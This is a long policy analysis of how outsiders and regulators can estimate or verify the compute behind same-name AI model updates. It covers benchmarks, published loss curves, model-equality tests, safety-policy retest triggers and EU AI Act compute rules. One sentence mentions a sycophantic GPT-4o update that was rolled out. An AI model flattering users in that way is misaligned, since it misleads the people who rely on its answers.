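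Differences in how a test is run can change a model's score more than an update does. Anthropic reported that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 59.4 percent for the June version. Epoch AI ran the October version on the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test. An outsider who compared Anthropic's June score with Epoch AI's October score would conclude that the update had made the model worse.

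Even a perfectly measured score wouldn't convert into FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index, which models the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers left training compute out of the equation because they wanted a measure that assumed no link between compute and capability.

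On their original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 1.81 in June 2024 to 1.97 in October. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gain equalled about three and a half months of progress at that rate, and Anthropic released the upgrade four months after the original. By this measure the upgrade looks unremarkable, whether Anthropic used a modest round of reinforcement learning or a new base model.

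Inferring compute from scores can even produce nonsense. GPT-4's index score fell by about four points between March and June 2023, although OpenAI had trained the June version further. Inferring compute from those scores would imply that the June version had received less training.

That leaves elapsed time, which put only a loose upper limit on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The invented 5 percent update shows how loose such a limit is. Suppose the developer releases it 30 days after the previous version and has 10,000 H100 chips running at 50 percent utilisation:

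10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (30 × 86,400) × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This limit is 28 times the compute of the update, so it rules out almost no plausible estimate. With this cluster, the limit would match the update's compute only if the two releases were about 25 hours apart. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, the limit is ten times higher. The real figure could be close to zero if the chips spent the month on something else.

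### Large gains from little training, and the reverse

Researchers knew early on that performance was a poor guide to the compute used after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use tools, prompting it better or having it choose the best of several answers. The paper compared them by compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training compute the original model would have needed to improve by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, where it was used, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

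If an update uses 1 percent as much compute as the base run but performs as if the developer had used five times the base run's compute, someone working backwards from the score would estimate that the update used as much compute as four base runs. That estimate would be 400 times too high. Some techniques in the survey involve no training, so the correct estimate of their training compute is zero.

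The survey dates from a time when post-training nearly always took little compute. Since then developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, particularly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the top index score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the faster growth roughly coincides with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. This is a correlation in time, but developers' own accounts also indicate a shift toward reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

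So an update that involved only post-training is no longer necessarily small. If the developer of the invented model followed xAI's recipe, repeating the reinforcement learning would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the base run. The new version could still have the same name, cut-off, price and base model as the old one. The clues can therefore lead to estimates that are too high or too low, and I know of no way to correct for this from the outside.

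### What OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed about base models

The best new evidence comes from the pretraining scores that Pachocki published for OpenAI in November 2026 and those that Anthropic published in response in December. The score, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is simple to compute. As Raschka explains, one gives the model a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each actual next token, and averages the results. A score of 0.904 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities was about 40 percent.

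OpenAI's chart labels these scores with the names of released models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. It only partially links names to base models, because readers have to infer from matching scores which names might share one. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Anthropic's reply, gives about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and about 0.902 for o3. One would expect GPT-4o and o1 to match if OpenAI had built both on the same base model.

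Two releases with exactly the same base weights must get the same perplexity score on the same text. Different base models can also score alike, so similar scores don't prove that two releases share a base model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores although OpenAI released them more than a year apart. It also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

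Matching scores are especially weak evidence of a shared base model when the releases are older. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's scores fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026, so two separate base models made five months apart might differ by less than 0.01. Scores have since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 0.013 a month, so a close match between two recent releases is better evidence than a match between two from 2024.

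The chart has only 13 models, too few to trace same-name updates, since OpenAI issued about a dozen versions under the names GPT-4 and GPT-4o alone. Scoring each ChatGPT version of GPT-4o separately would have shown whether the January 2025 update involved continued pretraining, which changes the base model.

Anthropic's data are more useful because they include a same-name update. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains the loss curve for the company's models. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index are 130, 133 and 140. "3.6" is almost certainly the October 2024 upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

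I now think it is much more likely that Anthropic reused the June base model for that upgrade than that it trained a new one. Nearly equal losses fit reuse much better, though they would also fit a new run that came out no better than the old one. Amodei's remarks had suggested that Anthropic might have made a better pretrained model of the same size, but a better model should have a lower loss.

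Outsiders still don't know how much post-training a model received, because post-training doesn't affect the loss. Kaplan gives this as a drawback of using loss to limit AI development. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than 3.6 with almost no change in loss, and o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o.

Open models show the same pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's base model loss and release date. For a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open reasoning models were improving overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result holds for closed models, but if it roughly does, about half of the progress on benchmarks doesn't show up in the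 base model's loss.

The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, in many cases much less, but he didn't list the models. A limit per training run also doesn't show how much compute an update adds, since a developer could describe the update as a separate run.

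### Detecting that the weights have changed

Outsiders are much better at establishing that an update happened than at estimating its compute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether an API still serves the same model. The user collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date, and compares them with the API's current answers to the same prompts. If the model hasn't changed, the two batches should look like draws from one distribution.

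To compare the batches, the test needs a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very simple one, the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. The test statistic is then

M = S_old,old + S_new,new − 2 · S_old,new

where each S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, within the old batch, within the new batch, or across the two. As an invented example, suppose answers within each batch agree at 12 positions out of 50 on average, but old and new answers agree at only 9. Then M = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the user shuffles all the answers into two random batches many times and checks how often M comes out that large.

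Gao and colleagues' test, set to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. They also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

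Like the Gemini users' informal comparison on Vertex AI, the test is too sensitive to show how much compute a change took. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, and after 42 training steps the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If each example was 1,000 tokens long, that fine-tune took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do in about two minutes.

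The distance M doesn't reliably grow with the amount of training. Some of the Llama services were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been, and the likely causes, such as compressed weights or faulty software, involve no training. Gao and colleagues also found that models from one family tend to give more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. M might therefore help someone guess whether two versions are related, but it wouldn't show how much compute was used to get from one to the other.

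The test can also miss a difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 were statistically different from OpenAI's. But the researchers caution that passing the test doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. To test a same-name update, the user must also have collected answers from the old version in advance.

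### Checking a developer's own records

The developer has the figures that outsiders lack, so the remaining option is to make its records checkable. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would let governments verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how it had produced those weights. If the developer left a run out of its records, the run would show up as saved weights that no record explains. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on a large cluster the inspectors didn't know about.

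*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the second part. The developer gives an inspector a training transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are weights saved at intervals during the run. The inspector repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. Another check takes less computation and uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on. If the developer lied about which data it used at a given stage, the model won't show that small improvement on the claimed data.

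The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false and the inspector repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 percent of the segments are false, repeating 60 segments chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one. For a run with 10,000 segments, that takes 0.6 percent of the original compute. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because large clusters don't reproduce a calculation exactly, and a dishonest developer could try to hide false segments within that tolerance.

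A verified transcript would show most of what outsiders can't determine, including whether an update started from the base model or the previous version and how many tokens the developer trained on. The public might still see only the conclusion, since Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way. Repeating the training steps confirms which answers the developer trained on, but not how many others the model generated and the developer discarded. In the invented example, generating those discarded answers more than tripled the compute of that stage. To count that compute, an inspector would also need logs of the generation or usage records from the chips that ran it.

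## Developers' safety policies that count compute since the last test

Three developers once planned to use compute to decide when to retest a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The plans were part of their frontier safety policies, which set out how companies will keep severe risks from their models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first one that September, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

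Early safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called for new tests after a set rise in effective compute. Anthropic's and Google's policies also called for new tests after a set period of accumulated fine-tuning, which matters more for same-name updates.

### How a developer would calculate effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose a developer doubles the FLOP in its next training run, and its new methods need only half as much compute to reach a given performance. Effective compute then rises fourfold:

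(C_new / C_old) × (efficiency gain) = 2 × 2 = 4

The developer can read C, the compute in FLOP, from its own records, but it has to infer the efficiency gain from the model's performance. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed estimating this from results such as loss on a test set. A developer could train a series of models with its old methods, plot their loss against compute, and find how much compute those methods would need to match the new model's loss. Dividing that amount by the old model's compute gives the multiple.

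As an invented example, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.1). Since 4^(−0.1) ≈ 0.87, a 13 percent cut in this part counts as a fourfold rise, however many FLOP it took. A 10 percent cut would count as 2.9-fold and a 15 percent cut as 5.1-fold, so a small measurement error could determine whether the developer has to run new tests.

Google used a similar definition and estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute meant a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure makes sense if a developer increases training data in proportion to model size, because compute then grows with the square of the size, and √6 is about 2.45.

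### The original triggers

| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time limit for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× | None |
| Google, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months |

The commitments were not equally firm. Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold rise in compute, even in the middle of a training run. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google wrote only that it was "aiming to" test at its intervals. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after a more than twofold rise in compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no time limit for retesting, but its testing team had to report to the company's leadership and board every month.

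Anthropic argued for fixed intervals because serious tests take time, so a model could cross a danger threshold between two of them. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids the warning at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 (6/4) before the model reaches the threshold, which lets training continue during testing. Google planned a sixfold margin with a sixfold interval, which left no room for training to continue during testing in the worst case.

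Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required full testing of any model that a preliminary check found "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Full testing was ideally to be finished within about a month. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full tests when neither condition applied, but could not waive them when one did.

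### Why the time limit matters more for same-name updates

The three updates to the invented model in the first section add 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to a base run of 9 × 10^24, which multiplies its training compute by 1.11. To reach a fourfold rise through FLOP alone, the developer would have to add 2.7 × 10^25, the equivalent of three more base runs. Reaching OpenAI's twofold trigger the same way would take more than one additional base run.

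Better methods could make up the difference, but the effective-compute multiple largely misses the methods that updates rely on. In 2024 Anthropic defined a rise in effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, so post-training doesn't change the figure. The upgrades from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 would each have a multiple of about one, or almost no rise, because the models' pretraining losses nearly match.

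Anthropic set the six-month limit to cover this gap. It measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. These improvements included better prompting and better software around the model, so the limit applied even when the weights stayed the same. If a developer released a small update every month, each far below the fourfold threshold, the limit would still require full tests after six months.

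By a rough calculation, the six-month time limit applies well before the fourfold compute limit when a model changes only through post-training. Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for post-training. The post-training factor was an informal guess. At threefold a year, six months of post-training would multiply effective compute by √3, or about 1.7. Reaching fourfold would take about 15 months, even if the developer could measure the growth perfectly.

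The time limit has a weakness, which is that it allows more change when progress is faster. By the same calculation, if post-training improved models tenfold a year, they could improve by a factor of 3.2 in six months. The limit also didn't delay any particular release, so a developer could finish its tests, ship a much-changed version the next week and wait almost six months before testing again. The rule compared a model with the last one to go through full tests, which need not have been an earlier version of the same model. Read literally, it would let full tests of a new flagship restart the six-month period for updates to an older model.

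### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could not check whether an upgrade had reached the fourfold trigger. Anthropic planned to combine results on several datasets, such as coding and science, and the combined figure depends on the weight each dataset gets. Suppose an upgrade is worth a sixfold rise in coding and a twofold rise in science. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale, the combined rise is √(6 × 2), or about 3.5, which is below the trigger. If coding gets three quarters of the weight, the combined rise is about 4.6, which is above it.

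Outsiders can count months more easily than compute, but to check the time limit they would need to know when the last full tests took place. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four months apart, which is longer than the old three-month limit and shorter than the six-month limit that took effect a week before the upgrade. This doesn't show that Anthropic missed a deadline, because the clock ran from a test, not a release. Anthropic (2026) did disclose a missed deadline in its log of policy changes, reporting that it finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after the three-month interval.

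The 2024 wording was also vague about timing, as Anthropic promised only to run the preliminary check "routinely". A critic argued in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company should instead commit to full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they didn't understand the objection. The critic had a point, because a six-month maximum would have given outsiders a deadline to hold the company to.

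Even when Anthropic stated that an upgrade had met neither condition, as it did for Claude Opus 4.1, readers could not check the effective compute themselves.

### What replaced the triggers

Anthropic first loosened its time limit and later dropped the multiple. It explained in 2024 that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Its review also found that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one domain it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. The employee who replied on LessWrong acknowledged significant shortfalls in drawing out the models' abilities, but said the models were too far from the danger levels for this to matter.

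The table shows the rules that the three companies set out in 2026.

| Company | When it examines an update | What happened to the old trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a report on all public models every 3 to 6 months, or separately if it judges a public model significantly more capable | Multiple dropped, a calendar interval kept, judgement added |
| Google | In a short check after a post-training run, with full tests if it judges the change material | Judgement replaced both triggers |
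| OpenAI | Before it deploys a model that its governance framework covers | Judgement, with no multiple mentioned |

Anthropic made the change in a complete rewrite in February 2026. Its main argument was that safety depends on all developers, so one company shouldn't bind itself to burdensome measures that its competitors ignore. That explains why it gave up an implied promise to pause development, but it has little bearing on how often to test. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still uses effective compute to help define when AI has dramatically sped up AI research. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a year at double speed brings 81-fold growth (9²).

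Google's new rule is the only one of the three written for successive versions of a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. After a post-training run, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully tested, considering its origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full tests only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

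This covers same-name updates better than the old sixfold trigger did, because the check follows the training. A version with modest continued pretraining would probably still count as the same model, so Google would check it as a new version. But Google decides what is material. The policy's section on disclosure deals mainly with warning governments about a dangerous model and doesn't mention publishing the checks on updates.

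OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. It promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which leaves OpenAI to decide whether an update counts as a release. Ten days later it finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, without publishing a system card for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, describes automated evaluations before deployment, followed by a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a risk threshold. OpenAI adds that risk assessment may continue after deployment, but doesn't say how often.

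### Fixed triggers or judgement

Everyone knows a fixed trigger in advance, and a developer under commercial pressure can't easily argue its way past it. The trigger also works before anyone knows how a model behaves. Under a judgement-based rule, the developer has to assess a change before it has the full test results, the same problem OpenAI had with its April 2025 update.

The argument against a compute trigger is that compute is the wrong measure for most updates. Post-training improves some abilities more than others, so no single compute multiple describes an upgrade like the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved much more at programming than at general knowledge. A developer that tests on a rigid schedule may also spend effort testing models that have hardly changed.

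Anthropic's 2024 design avoided most of this by using the triggers as a minimum and allowing its staff to add tests. Its problem was the burden of frequent testing, which longer intervals or less demanding automated tests could have reduced without removing the minimum. Google's check after post-training would work well alongside such a minimum but is a weaker safeguard alone.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger level, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections. They conclude that the new policy describes the company's constraints more honestly, although it still relies largely on self-reporting. Companies have the same incentive when they judge whether an update is "significantly more capable", since a yes means more work and more publicity.

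Outsiders can check Anthropic's new schedule more easily than the old one in one respect, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared within six months. But an update that the company released and withdrew between two reports could go without an analysis unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable. The reports needn't include compute figures. Anthropic may remove details of its models and training methods from the public version, and outside reviewers who see the full text may not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size.

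## The EU AI Act: one model through all its updates

The safety policies in the previous section leave each company to decide when an update needs new tests. EU law also puts duties on developers, and whether an update triggers any of them depends on whether the updated model still counts as the same model. The main text on this is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

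### What counts as one model

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The large chat models are far above that threshold.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. The model remains the same model whatever the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to it, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers merge weights, distil models and quantise them (store each weight with fewer digits), which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

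The model's public name has no role in the definition. Applied to the earlier cases, the rule gives results that don't match the names.

| What the public saw | Likely result under the Commission's rule |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | One model, because V3.1 continued the pretraining of V3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June and October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably one model, because their pretraining losses nearly match |
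| The ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o, May 2024 to April 2025 | Probably one model, even if the January 2025 update continued the pretraining |
| The API name deepseek-chat, which moved from V3.2 to V4-Flash | Probably two models, because V4-Flash most likely had its own pretraining run |

The rule is least clear for continued pretraining, because the Commission gives no size at which it becomes a second "large pre-training run". DeepSeek's 840 billion extra tokens were clearly too few, at under 6 percent of the original run. If a developer continued pretraining a model on as many tokens as it had used the first time, the result could reasonably be considered either the same model or a new one.

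The rule helps regulators because a developer can't reset its compute total to zero by renaming the model, and nobody has to argue over whether a given fine-tune produced a new one. The developer must also keep the model's technical documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The drawback is that a model can change drastically without legally becoming a new one, so duties that arise once per model don't arise again.

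### When another company does the training

The Commission treats a downstream modifier, a company that further trains someone else's model, differently. It becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

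For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how the same further training is treated in the two situations, assuming the original developer has already notified the Commission of the model.

| Further training (FLOP) | Share of the original | Done by the original developer | Done by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3% | Same model, no new notification | No duties as a provider |
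| 9 × 10^24 | 30% | Same model, no new notification | No duties as a provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Same model, no new notification | Becomes a provider and must notify the Commission |

In the last row, the Commission would get a compute figure for the modification only if someone other than the original developer had made it. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else will change the model's risks, whereas a developer that modifies its own model must already assess the risks continuously. That justifies different safety duties, but it doesn't explain why the Commission should know the size of someone else's modification and not the developer's own.

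The test is relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. Under a fixed FLOP limit, a company could train a small model on far more new data than a large one before becoming a provider.

A modifier often can't know the original model's training compute. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model keeps its compute secret, a customer who can't estimate it therefore becomes a provider at about a third of the compute that would otherwise apply.

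Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights, which can make it unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That points to the original developer as the modifier, in which case the customer's fine-tune would be part of the original model's lifecycle.

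In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the one-third test, but expected the number to rise as companies spend more compute on modifying models. A company that becomes a provider by meeting the test has to document only its modification and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full safety duties.

The Commission consulted on an earlier draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the final text raised the compute threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP and added the condition about the kinds of output. The Commission explained that several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP but were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The higher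 threshold also helps small modifiers. When the original is an ordinary general-purpose model of unknown size, it raises their limit tenfold, to a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither change affects the lifecycle rule or the models in the case studies, which are far above the threshold.

### One notification per model

A developer's two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before any training does. Developers allocate compute in advance, so the Commission tells them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they notify the Commission at that point. If it is below, they must monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

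The notification gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the developer estimated it. Because the permitted error is 30 percent, the actual compute in this example could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the same hypothetical base run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP is followed by two updates of 10^24 each. The first update brings the total to exactly 10^25, which doesn't trigger a notification because the Act requires more than 10^25. The second brings it to 1.1 × 10^25 and triggers one. If the developer planned both updates before pretraining, it should notify before pretraining. If it decides on the second update a year after release, the two weeks start when it knows the update will take the total above 10^25, which may be before the update's training begins.

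Now suppose the base run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer notifies the Commission once, before the run. The same two updates bring the total to 3.2 × 10^25, and no new notification is due. This would be true even if the updates doubled the total. The Commission currently lists only two triggers for notification: a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or a model results from modifying a systemic-risk model by enough to exceed the one-third test. The first happens once per model, and the second applies to modifications by other companies.

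So the EU system is most sensitive to updates of models just below the threshold. The largest models, whose updates probably use the most compute, cross the threshold before their first release.

An update can trigger a second notification only if the Commission has excused the model from the extra duties that come with systemic risk. A developer that notifies the Commission can argue that its model, despite the compute, is not among the most advanced and therefore poses no systemic risk. It can support this with benchmark results or forecasts, but not with safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of managing an existing risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. A heavy round of reinforcement learning that moved an excused model close to the frontier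 would be such a change.

### What goes into the sum

The Commission's general rule is that the developer's total includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

| Compute used for | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
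| Training other weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs the developer used for distillation | No |
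| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |

Discarded samples can add a lot to the compute count. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement learning here, but the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning fit the description. In the invented example, counting them more than tripled the compute of the reinforcement learning stage.

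Amodei denied a rumour that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on a larger model's outputs. If the rumour had been true, Anthropic would have counted the compute used to generate those outputs, if they were private, but the exclusion of parent models would have let it leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer can therefore put much of its compute into a model that it never releases and report a modest total for the distilled one.

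The list is harder to apply to rejected versions, such as the other candidates that OpenAI trained for its April 2025 update. In the invented version of that case, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer counts only the released candidate and 1.34 × 10^25 if it counts all ten, so it has to notify the Commission only if the rejected candidates count. They look most like failed experiments, since their weights are not in the released model and the staff learned only that another recipe was better. But the developer had to train all ten to find the best, and the Commission counts discarded samples for the same reason. Excluding the rejected candidates seems the better reading, because the Commission's rule on discarded samples is about generating training data. If the developer merged the weights of several candidates, it would have to count each one it merged.

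The lifecycle rule creates a similar problem for developers that return to the base model for each update. In the earlier example of a launch version and five updates, no version took more than 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But the Commission regards all six as one model, which took 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The guidelines don't address this case. The phrase "cumulative amount of compute used to train the model" favours adding up all six rounds, but the general rule about compute that contributed to the model's capabilities favours counting only the rounds that produced the weights in question. Given this ambiguity, a cautious developer would notify the Commission.

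### Does training after release count at all?

Read literally, Recital 111 of the Act excludes updates from the total. The recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. On this reading, the invented model would stay at 9 × 10^24 FLOP after release, and its developer would never have to notify the Commission.

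The European Commission quotes the recital in the annex to its guidelines without discussing those three words. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it tells developers to track compute over a model's entire lifecycle, including after release, so it clearly believes that later training counts.

The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better. If the count stopped at release, a developer could release a lightly trained model early, do most of its training afterwards and never reach the threshold. The article that sets the threshold also refers to the compute used for a model's training and sets no time limit, and in EU law a recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it. One can also read the recital as referring to each version's own deployment. For example, the training for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place before Anthropic deployed that version.

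That last reading fits badly with the Commission's own definition, however. If every version belongs to one model, it is natural to say that the model is deployed only once, when its first version is released. The Act likewise defines placing a model on the market as making it available for the first time. A developer whose updates had just pushed a model over 10^25 FLOP could reasonably argue that the Commission can't treat the versions as one model when it adds up their compute and as several models when it interprets the recital. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

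### Records under the Code of Practice

A company can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. The Code's transparency chapter includes a form in which signatories document each model, including the amount of compute used to train it. The compute figure is meant for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities, which have to request it. Companies that build products on the model don't get it, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

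The EU AI Act separates documentation for the authorities from documentation for companies that build on a model. According to the European Commission, the first covers computational resources and energy consumption, while the second covers the model's tasks, technical requirements and training data.

The form fits the lifecycle rule closely, because the developer lists the publicly available versions it covers next to the model's name. One form could therefore have covered the three dated GPT-4o snapshots. The developer must update the documentation when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep the old editions until ten years after the model came onto the market.

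Those old editions may be the best record anywhere of an update's compute. The AI Office could request successive editions and subtract the earlier total from the later one. This subtraction fails for outsiders, but it would work with a developer's own totals if the developer used the same method both times. Rounding would still hide small updates. With totals given to two significant figures, as in a notification, an update of 10^24 FLOP would move a model from 3.0 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25, but one of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would not show up.

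The Code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to write a model report that describes the risks and explains why they consider them acceptable. A signatory must update this report when it has reason to believe that something, such as further post-training, has materially undermined that justification. If the signatory's own change to the model is the cause, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

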